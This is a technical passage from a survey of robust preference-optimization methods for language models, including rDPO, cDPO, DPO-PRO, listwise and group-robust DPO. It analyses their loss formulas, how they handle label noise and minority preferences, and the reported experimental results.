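Each added term changes how strongly a comparison pulls the policy towards the recorded choice. In DPO the pull at margin m is 1 − sigmoid(m), which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. cDPO subtracts 0.1 from it, so the pull vanishes at a margin of 2.2 and reverses beyond that. The worst-case label also subtracts 0.1 at positive margins but leaves the pull unchanged at negative ones. rDPO adds 0.125 to the pull at every margin, so its loss on a single comparison has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a limit on the size of the parameters, which keeps the margin finite.

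### Why rDPO raises confidence

Random label flips bias DPO towards indifference. If the correct label has a margin of 2 and 10% of labels are wrong, the average DPO loss is 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.1 × 2.127 = 0.327, which is the loss cDPO assigns to the correct label. The average DPO loss on noisy labels already contains the extra term e · m, and cDPO adds it a second time. The average rDPO loss on the same labels is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, which equals the DPO loss without noise. The two are equal at any margin, so the rDPO loss on noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

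If a share p of the recorded choices are for A, rDPO fits a preference of (p − e) / (1 − 2e). When everyone prefers A and 20% of labels are wrong, DPO fits 80%, cDPO with e = 0.2 fits 68%, and rDPO with the same e approaches 100%.

cDPO can also be derived as an approximation to a loss that models the flips, −log[(1 − e) · sigmoid(m) + e · sigmoid(−m)]. By Jensen's inequality, cDPO is an upper bound on this loss. Chowdhury and colleagues object that both losses are biased, but the objection has much more force against cDPO. On a single prompt with unlimited data, the loss that models the flips has its minimum at the same preference as rDPO. Replacing that loss with its upper bound is what turns a correction for noise into extra caution.

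Removing the bias increases the variance. Flipping a label changes the DPO loss by m and the rDPO loss by m / (1 − 2e). With 40% of labels wrong, the change is five times as large for rDPO, and the variance is 25 times as large. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues for log-linear policies, rDPO also needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many at this flip rate.

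Their first experiment matches these assumptions closely. GPT-2 large completed film reviews, a sentiment classifier determined the better of two completions, and the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels at random. After 1,000 steps on the noisy labels, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. Conservative labels did help when the researchers applied the same corrections to a reward model and then trained the policy with PPO. The conservative version scored 0.87, against 0.78 with no correction and 0.94 for the rDPO-style loss.

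The second experiment used Anthropic HH, whose flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates for rDPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and then used it for cDPO without separate tuning. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate improved over the untuned model's by 51.2% for rDPO, 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. At this flip rate, when the margin is near zero, rDPO's gradient is 25% larger than DPO's and cDPO's is 20% smaller. Some of the difference in win rates may therefore reflect how fast each policy moved away from the reference rather than how well each method handled label errors.

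### DPO-PRO: more doubt for ambiguous labels

Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only the labels. They argue that developers control which prompts and responses enter the dataset, so uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grow. Labels from unreliable judges and inconsistent annotators stay noisy however much data developers collect. An adversary that can also change prompts and responses may make the policy guard against cases that never arise. The argument is convincing for label noise but weaker for deployment, where users may ask different questions from those in the training data.

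DPO-PRO starts from a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that the first response is preferred. The adversary can replace it with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

a set based on the chi-square distance. The loss is linear in p, so the adversary goes to the edge of the set. If the policy favours the first response, it picks p = q − sqrt(ρ · q(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative. If the policy favours the second, it picks q + sqrt(ρ · q(1 − q)), or 1 if that is larger. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, the objective is the DPO loss on the soft label plus a penalty of

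sqrt(ρ · q(1 − q)) · |m|.

The penalty is largest when the label is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.1, the policy fits a soft label of 70% as 56% and a soft label of 95% as 88%. For any soft label between 35% and 65%, the best fit is 50%.

A hard label has q equal to 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO becomes DPO. The method therefore applies no penalty to a label based on a single vote but penalizes one based on nine votes out of ten, although the single vote is weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing hard labels of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, which gives cDPO with an added penalty. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, a positive margin m then adds about 0.195 · m to the loss.

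They tested DPO-PRO on the UltraFeedback dataset with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A reward model supplied the soft labels, and they added noise by mixing each one with its reverse. At 30% noise, for example, a soft label of 90% becomes 66%. The table shows the percentage of wins against the dataset's preferred responses, first as judged by a reward model and then by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
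|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

In Kim and colleagues' table, DPO and Dr. DPO both have higher win rates and average rewards at 30% noise than DPO-PRO has at any radius. This contradicts their statement that DPO-PRO beats the other methods on the reward-model measures at every noise level.

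DPO-PRO leads clearly only at 60% noise, where the labels favour the wrong response on every pair. A soft label of 90% becomes 42%, and all labels fall between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the best fit is therefore 50% on every pair, which keeps the policy at the reference model. DPO-PRO does better here because it learns less from the reversed labels. The tables omit the untuned model's win rate, which would be the natural baseline.

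In a second test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers in a health programme should receive calls from health workers. GPT-4o-mini judged each training pair ten times to produce a soft label. Without added label noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. DPO-PRO's win rate was almost 29 points higher with the noise, and Dr. DPO's was almost 15 points higher. Noise should not improve training by that much, so the test may be too variable to rank the methods.

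### When the policy produces the comparisons

In online alignment, the policy being trained generates the responses, and annotators or a reward model compare them during training. Errors can then compound, because the policy learns to exploit a quirk of the judge and produces more responses that trigger it. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the adversary shift the judge's preference probability on every pair by up to ρ. By the identity above, the worst-case objective is exactly

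average loss + ρ · average of |m|,

where both averages are over pairs that the policy generates.

The penalty applies on both sides of zero because the judge's probability can move either way, whereas a hard label can only move towards the other response. If the judge prefers A with probability p, the policy fits p − ρ, or 50% if p is within ρ of 50%. The formula holds for any policy with well-defined probability ratios, but the convergence proof covers only log-linear policies with a finite list of responses.

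A policy that generates its own comparisons can also avoid the penalty by nearly always giving the same answer. It then rarely generates two different responses, so the average penalty is small even if the policy has moved far from the reference. Li and colleagues show that the penalty is not convex, using an example with two responses and one parameter θ, the log-odds of the first response. Before scaling by ρ and β, the average penalty is 0.39 at θ = 1, 0.42 at θ = 2 and 0.07 at θ = 5.

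Their experiment trains a seven-parameter policy to choose among 12 fixed answers, using a judge biased towards a style feature whenever that feature conflicts with true quality. With a bias of up to 0.075 and an adversary of the same strength, the robust objective lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the unbiased judge from 0.6923 to 0.6931. The worst-case loss improved in all ten runs. However, 0.6931 is log 2, the loss of a policy that has no preference relative to the reference. The average penalty before scaling was 0.0025, against 0.4928 without robustness, so the robust policy had apparently learned almost nothing.

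A tuned KL penalty gave nearly the same result, with a worst-case loss of 0.6933. When Li and colleagues instead looked for the largest radius that lowered true reward by at most 0.001, it was 2.5% of the radius that matched the judge's actual bias. They conclude that the choice of radius depends on how much risk developers will tolerate.

### Worst-case rankings

Some datasets rank several responses to a prompt, and *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends the worst-case label to these rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score, here β · log(π/π_ref). With two responses, this is the DPO model.

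The adversary can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to other rankings. The loss is linear in these probabilities, so the adversary puts the whole share on the ranking with the highest loss:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · loss of the observed ranking + ρ · highest loss of any ranking.

Four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million, but the adversary need not check them all. The worst ranking simply lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. To see why, write the loss as

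−(sum of all scores) + sum over stages of log(sum of exp(score) for the responses still remaining).

The first part is the same for every ranking. Swapping two neighbouring responses so that the lower-scoring one comes first changes only the stage after the first of them has left. The higher-scoring response now remains at that stage in place of the lower-scoring one, so the sum inside the logarithm grows and the loss rises. Repeating such swaps leads to the ascending order.

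For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking that agrees with the scores has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87.

Because the adversary treats each prompt separately, a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the loss, which is not true for the total variation adversary of Mandal and colleagues. For log-linear policies and fixed lists, the method of Wu, Qian and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε² prompts to come within ε of the lowest loss, compared with about 1/ε⁴ comparisons for Mandal and colleagues' DPO method. In the online setting, where the lists depend on the policy, the method of Wu, Qian and colleagues matches the rate of Li and colleagues, but is guaranteed to reach only an approximately stationary point.

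They first tested the method offline on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and top-rank corruption moves a lower-ranked response to first place. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows Kendall's τ, which measures agreement with clean test rankings (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse).

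| Training rankings | DPO | Listwise, not robust | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie, 40% corrupted | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie, all corrupted | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank, 40% corrupted | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank, all corrupted | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With a radius of ρ = 0.05, the robust loss beat the ordinary listwise loss in all four noisy settings, and in all four on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the gains were below 0.02, and the main results have no error bars. The robust loss did worse than the ordinary loss on clean rankings at both radii, and with ρ = 0.10 it also did worse in seven of the eight noisy settings. The useful radius was far smaller than the share of corrupted rankings, so the benefit probably comes more from mild regularization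 than from a guarantee against the corruption.

In the online test, a fixed reward model ranked responses the policy generated. For Qwen3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen response 23.8% of the time with four responses and no robustness, 28.9% with ρ = 0.05 and 25.8% with ρ = 0.10. The model scored 24.6% before preference tuning. Most of the percentages fit a test set of 256 prompts, which would give each win rate near 25% a standard error of about 2.7 points. The gain from robustness is therefore only suggestive, especially since the smaller model did best at a different radius, ρ = 0.02.

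A label or rank covers a whole response, but an annotator may be right about one paragraph and wrong about another. 2D-DPO, a DPO variant, trains on scores for separate segments of a response, so the noise can differ between segments. Corrections for flipped labels could in principle apply to each segment.

### What developers must know, and what happens to a minority

The table shows what each method fits to one pair from the earlier example of two populations, in which 80% of choices are for A and the rest are either errors or a minority's preference. For DPO-PRO, the soft label is the 80% vote share.

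| Method | Known or chosen in advance | Fitted preference for A | Loss of the 20%, if they prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 80% | 1.61 |
| cDPO, e = 0.2 | Flip rate | 68% | 1.14 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | Soft labels and radius | 67% | 1.12 |
| Worst-case hard label, r = 0.2 | Radius | 64% | 1.02 |
| Oracle-robust, ρ = 0.2 | Radius | 60% | 0.92 |
| rDPO, e = 0.2 | Flip rate | approaches 100% | grows without limit |

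The four cautious methods reduce the minority's loss, but they protect errors just as much and cannot move the policy past indifference. Dr. DPO, a reweighting method from Wu, Xie and colleagues, moves in the same direction as rDPO and also erases the minority.

DPO-PRO's protection depends on the source of its soft labels. If the labels are vote shares, large minorities gain most. A 40% minority lowers the fitted preference for the majority's choice from 60% to 50%, while a 5% minority lowers it only from 95% to 88%. If a language model supplies the labels, they measure the model's uncertainty, which may be low on a question that divides people.

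rDPO requires the flip rate to be correct and the same for all comparisons. *RE-PO* attributes label noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and careless or adversarial feedback, and these are unlikely to affect every comparison equally. Suppose everyone prefers A, but 5% of labels are wrong on easy prompts and 35% on hard ones. With e = 0.2, rDPO pushes the margin on easy prompts up without limit but fits only 75% on hard ones.

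Asking annotators the same question twice is a better way to set the flip rate than tuning it for accuracy on pooled data, which rewards agreement with the majority. If each answer is an error with independent probability e, an annotator's two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In the 80/20 example from the start, where 74% of choices are for A, suppose that the one in ten choices that go against an annotator's own preference are errors. Repeated answers would then differ 18% of the time, which gives e = 0.1. rDPO would fit (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%, the true share of people who prefer A, so the minority would still count in proportion to its size.

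## What does worst-case training cost on average?

Average training minimizes the average loss on the training data, so any worst-case objective must raise that loss. In the 80/20 example, the worst-group objective raises it from 0.57 to 0.69. Accuracy on test data can rise or fall. Mandal and colleagues measured the effect in most detail, training reward models and policies at six radii of the total variation set and comparing each with standard training.

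### What a radius means for a small batch

Their algorithm searches for the worst weights within each batch. Each processor handled 16 comparisons at a time when training reward models and 8 when training policies. The total variation distance between equal weights on n comparisons and all the weight on one of them is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.94 for 16 comparisons and 0.875 for 8. This distance is below 1 for every batch size, so a radius of 1 always lets the adversary put all the weight on the hardest comparison, and each update then ignores the rest of the batch.

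The model will almost always order that comparison wrongly. The standard reward model ordered 76.5% of test pairs correctly on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied its training data. At that accuracy, only about one in 70 batches of 16 pairs contains no misordered pair. Whether these pairs are label errors, minority preferences or just difficult, training on them alone repeatedly pushes the model to reverse what it has learned.

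### Reward models hold steady, then collapse

RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two given answers higher. It has four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), which count equally in the average. The table shows percent accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with standard errors over five runs, and for single runs of Gemma and the larger Mistral-7B. The second column assumes that each processor finds the weights for its own 16 comparisons.

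| Radius | Weight on the hardest of 16 | Gemma average, five runs | Hard chat, five runs | Reasoning, five runs | Gemma average, one run | Mistral average, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0.06 | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 | 66.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
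| 0.6 | 0.66 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 33.6 | 50.5 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 37.3 | 47.4 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

Mandal and colleagues call 0.2 the optimal radius for Gemma, but its lead of 0.6 points over standard training is about one standard error of the difference. At that radius, the clearest effect is a loss of 2.5 points in hard chat, which is more than three standard errors. The gain of 4.6 points in reasoning is nearly two. On Mistral, no radius beat standard training.

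The five-run averages and the single Gemma run differ sharply from a radius of 0.4 onwards. At a radius of 1.0, the single run scored 73.4, while the five runs averaged 46.4 with a standard error of 8.7. That implies a standard deviation of about 19 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others trained almost normally. If so, a large radius mainly raises the risk that training fails, and a developer who trains only one model could miss the problem.

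The paper's most striking gains, on parts of the reasoning category, also come from the single run. Mandal and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on mathematics, from 47.7 to 71.1, at a radius of 0.4. At that radius, the five-run average for reasoning as a whole falls by almost 15 points. The other gains they list, of 2.4 to 5.5 points on three sets of programming problems, come from radii of 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing the best radius for each subset after seeing the results overstates what any one model would achieve.

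The safe range of radii also changed with the training data, so a developer cannot assume that the best radius for one dataset is safe on another. When Anthropic HH was left out of Unified-Feedback, which combines several datasets, the RewardBench average stayed within two points of standard training up to a radius of 0.8 and then fell from 72.3 to 66.7. Without the Chatbot Arena conversations, it fell from 72.4 at a radius of 0.2 to 69.2 at 0.4 and 51.8 at 0.6. With a chi-square set in place of total variation, the average dropped from 74.5 at a radius of 0.2 to 56.5 at 0.4.

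These experiments also roughly show how much results vary between runs. Two standard reward models trained without HH scored 73.6 and 73.0 on RewardBench and 75.8 and 73.6 on another test set, MT Bench. Most of the gains from small radii are no larger than the differences between these two models.

### DPO gains from larger radii

Robust DPO behaved differently. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the tuned policies ordered correctly. Unified-Feedback is the in-distribution test, and the other two datasets are tests under distribution shift.

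| Radius | Gemma: Unified-Feedback | Gemma: HHH-Alignment | Gemma: MT Bench | Mistral: Unified-Feedback | Mistral: HHH-Alignment | Mistral: MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
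| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

On Gemma, in-distribution accuracy rises with every increase in the radius. The HHH-Alignment score hardly changes until it peaks at a radius of 0.8, then drops by six points at 1.0. Mistral gains more, peaking at 80.6 on HHH-Alignment at a radius of 0.4, and also drops at 1.0. The Gemma scores have error margins and the Mistral scores do not, but the paper does not report how many runs the margins cover.

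An increase in in-distribution accuracy is odd for a method that should give up average performance for protection on other distributions. Mandal and colleagues do not explain it. Standard DPO may not have converged after its single pass through 400,000 comparisons. Another possibility is that the average loss rewards a policy for widening margins on pairs it already orders correctly, whereas the adversary shifts weight to pairs the policy gets wrong, where accuracy can improve. In either case, the gain would come from better use of training time, and a higher learning rate or a longer run might provide it too.

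These scores measure how a policy ranks answers that someone else wrote, so they don't show whether its own answers improved. For RewardBench, the paper counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so a policy may rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. This may partly explain why standard DPO ranked only 13.2% of the mathematics pairs correctly, far below the 50% expected by chance.

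At a radius of 1.0, robust DPO raised the RewardBench average from 50.3 to 57.0. This was its best result on that benchmark, but the same radius gave its worst result on HHH-Alignment. About 4.9 of the 6.7 points gained on RewardBench come from mathematics, which counts for half of the reasoning score. The mathematics score rose to 52.1%, close to chance.

Robust PPO shows the same pattern in a single run on Gemma. With a radius of 0.1, the reasoning score rose by 10 points because the mathematics score increased from 14.1% to 38.3%, while scores fell on all six sets of programming problems. On the three other test sets, no radius changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 1.7 points. This held even at a radius of 1.0, where Mandal and colleagues used reward models trained at the same radius. The policies may have changed too little for the radius to matter, since they trained on only 5,000 comparisons.

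On Mistral, robust PPO gained as much as 26 points only because standard PPO did worse than chance, scoring 31% to 42% on the three test sets. The best robust version scored between 48% and 58%, while standard DPO with the same base model scored at least 67.7% on all three.

### Mixing the average and the worst group

A radius is one way to limit how far training moves from the average. Ramesh and colleagues provide a more direct one for known groups in an appendix to their paper on GR-DPO. Their trade-off objective is

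(1 − χ) · (μ_1 L_1 + … + μ_K L_K) + χ · max over g of L_g,

where L_g is the DPO loss of group g, the μ_g are fixed group weights that add up to one, and χ lies between 0 and 1. If χ is 0, only the fixed weights matter. If χ is 1, the objective is GR-DPO. The fixed weights can be equal, or they can match the groups' shares of the data, in which case the first term is the ordinary average loss.

The maximum equals the highest weighted sum over adaptive weights α_g, so the objective is also the maximum over α of

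the sum over g of [(1 − χ) μ_g + χ α_g] · L_g.

With this form, the policy update must use (1 − χ) μ_g + χ α_g in place of α_g. The rule for updating the adaptive weights can stay the same, because χ only rescales its step size.

The mixture also keeps a few unusual comparisons from dominating training. In the earlier three-step example, one surprising comparison raised the minority's adaptive weight to 0.63, which multiplied its gradient by 3.15. With χ = 0.25 and fixed weights equal to the data shares, the combined weight would be 0.31 and the gradient would be multiplied by 1.5. The combined weight could not exceed 0.40, however high the minority's losses climbed.

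The fixed weights matter as much as χ. With equal fixed weights, the original 80/20 example gives a 50% preference for A at every value of χ, because equal weighting already produces the worst-group solution. With weights equal to the data shares, raising χ lowers the preference for A from 74% to 50%, with no further effect above χ = 0.375.

The trade-off is smoother when the groups agree but differ in how consistent they are. Suppose 80% of the data comes from a group that chooses A 90% of the time, and 20% comes from a group that chooses A 60% of the time. Both groups share one policy, which has no group labels. The smaller group has the higher loss under any policy that chooses A between 60% and 90% of the time, so all the adaptive weight goes to that group.

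| χ | Fitted preference for A | Smaller group's loss | Larger group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.838 | 0.340 | 0.440 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.755 | 0.375 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.706 | 0.423 | 0.480 |
| 0.75 | 66% | 0.681 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.551 | 0.576 |

The first quarter of the range achieves half of the possible improvement for the smaller group and adds 8% of the total increase in average loss. The last quarter achieves only 5% of the improvement but adds 40% of the increase.

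In general, near the best policy for a given χ, a small reduction in the worst group's loss raises the average loss by χ/(1 − χ) times as much. This ratio is 1/3 at χ = 0.25 and 3 at χ = 0.75. Developers who can say how much average loss they would accept for a given reduction in worst-group loss can therefore calculate χ instead of tuning it. This assumes that loss measures how badly off a group is.

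Ramesh and colleagues do not vary χ in their main experiments and leave how to tune it to future work. Their survey study reported worst-group results but not the average.

### Average and worst-group accuracy side by side

Jian and Yang do report both numbers, for groups that a clustering algorithm formed from texts. The table shows percent accuracy on test data similar to the training data.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B, average | LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst group |
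|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 88.75 | 86.19 |
| Group weights only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 89.03 | 87.02 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 87.53 | 84.17 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 84.16 | 81.00 |

On the Qwen model, group weights lowered average accuracy by two points and did not improve the worst group's accuracy. On the LLaMA model, they slightly improved both. Averaged over the two models and all five test conditions, including the shifted ones, group weights changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points and raised the worst group's accuracy by about 0.3.

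On Qwen, WDPO lowered average accuracy by two points and raised worst-group accuracy by more than six, the kind of trade-off worst-case training is supposed to offer. On LLaMA, it lowered both. Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of high-loss comparisons, also raised worst-group accuracy on Qwen, although its objective should lower it. A method can therefore help the worst group without any mechanism that favours it, perhaps by keeping a small model from overfitting.

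Training against small disturbances of the prompt, without group weights, also raised the worst group's accuracy on Qwen, to 83.77%, and lowered average accuracy by about one point. The full TPO method, which adds group weights and a penalty on confident margins, reached 85.12% for the worst group and 86.95% on average, slightly above DPO. The results have no error bars. They also don't show what a national or demographic minority would gain, because the clusters are not groups of people.

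The earlier tests of MaxMin-RLHF and of group-robust DPO on financial regulation were too small to measure how much worst-case training harms the majority or lowers average quality.

### Do simpler remedies work as well?

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups by size, which is the trade-off objective with χ = 0 and equal fixed weights. In the synthetic study, balancing helped only when the groups differed in size, but it sometimes did better than the worst-group objective. When the two groups differed in both size and difficulty and the policy could not tell them apart, Ramesh and colleagues found that balanced IPO had a lower worst-group reward error than GR-IPO, which overfitted.

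Neither of the two main studies of group weights includes a comparable test on a language model. Ramesh and colleagues compared GR-IPO only with unbalanced IPO on the survey data, and Jian and Yang compared TPO with DPO and other robust methods. It is therefore unknown how much of GR-IPO's gain on the survey data a balanced baseline would match.

Early stopping matters because reweighting loses its effect if training continues long enough. Suppose a model is large enough to memorize the data, so training can raise the margin of each comparison independently. The margin m of a comparison with weight w then grows at a rate of w · (1 − sigmoid(m)), which is roughly w · exp(−m) once the margin is large. After training time t, the margin is about log(w · t). Giving a comparison ten times the weight thus adds only log 10, or about 2.3, to its margin, even as all the margins keep growing. The weights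 determine which comparisons the policy learns first but have little influence on what it eventually learns. This fits the earlier finding in classification that group DRO needs early stopping or other strong regularization to help the worst group.

Early stopping may also make the worst-case objective unnecessary. Xu and colleagues compared KLDPO with DPO trained for two epochs. Jian and Yang later tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO for one epoch, also using responses sampled from the model and scored by ArmoRM, and ran the same benchmarks. The table compares the results, in percent.

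| Benchmark | DPO, two epochs (Xu and colleagues) | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 (Xu and colleagues) | DPO, one epoch (Jian and Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 72 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 |
| MATH | 3 | 24 | 19.5 |
| GPQA | 29 | 29 | 30.0 |
| MUSR | 44 | 34 | 38.0 |
| MMLU | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

The DPO model trained for one epoch looks much more like KLDPO than like the other DPO model. It recovers most of KLDPO's advantage on MATH, exceeds it on IFEval, and loses less on MUSR. The two studies may have used different prompts and values of β, so the number of epochs may not be the only cause. The 3-billion-parameter model is a partial exception, since one epoch of DPO scored 21.4% on MATH, above KLDPO's 19%, but 61.5% on IFEval, well below KLDPO's 74%.

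Robust training added less over this stronger baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter model, TPO raised IFEval scores by 2 to 4 points and changed scores on every other benchmark by at most 1.4 points in either direction. Its label-flip radii were at most 0.01, so the experiment shows that mild robustness barely lowers average performance, but it did not test large radii.

A stronger KL penalty is another simple option, since it limits how far the policy moves regardless of the weights. In the small experiment of Li and colleagues, a tuned penalty came within 0.0001 of the robust objective's worst-case loss. Mandal and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every DPO run and didn't compare other values, so their results don't show whether a different penalty would match the gains from a larger radius.

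Developers can also change the mix of training data as training proceeds. Mandal and colleagues cite *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado and colleagues, 2025), which does this for DPO to balance performance across tasks. They also mention a pre-training method that adjusts the composition of each batch according to the loss, and call it very similar to their own. They object that data mixing has no stated distance between the training distribution and the distributions it protects against.

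Mixing and weighting can do the same thing. In the GR-DPO example, the algorithm draws the minority in 20% of steps and multiplies its gradient by 3.15. Drawing the minority in 63% of steps with no multiplier gives the same gradient on average, and the updates vary less in size. The methods differ in how they choose the weights. GR-DPO uses each group's accumulated loss, whereas a mixing rule could respond to how much a group is still improving. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Jian and Yang included a data-mixing method among their baselines.
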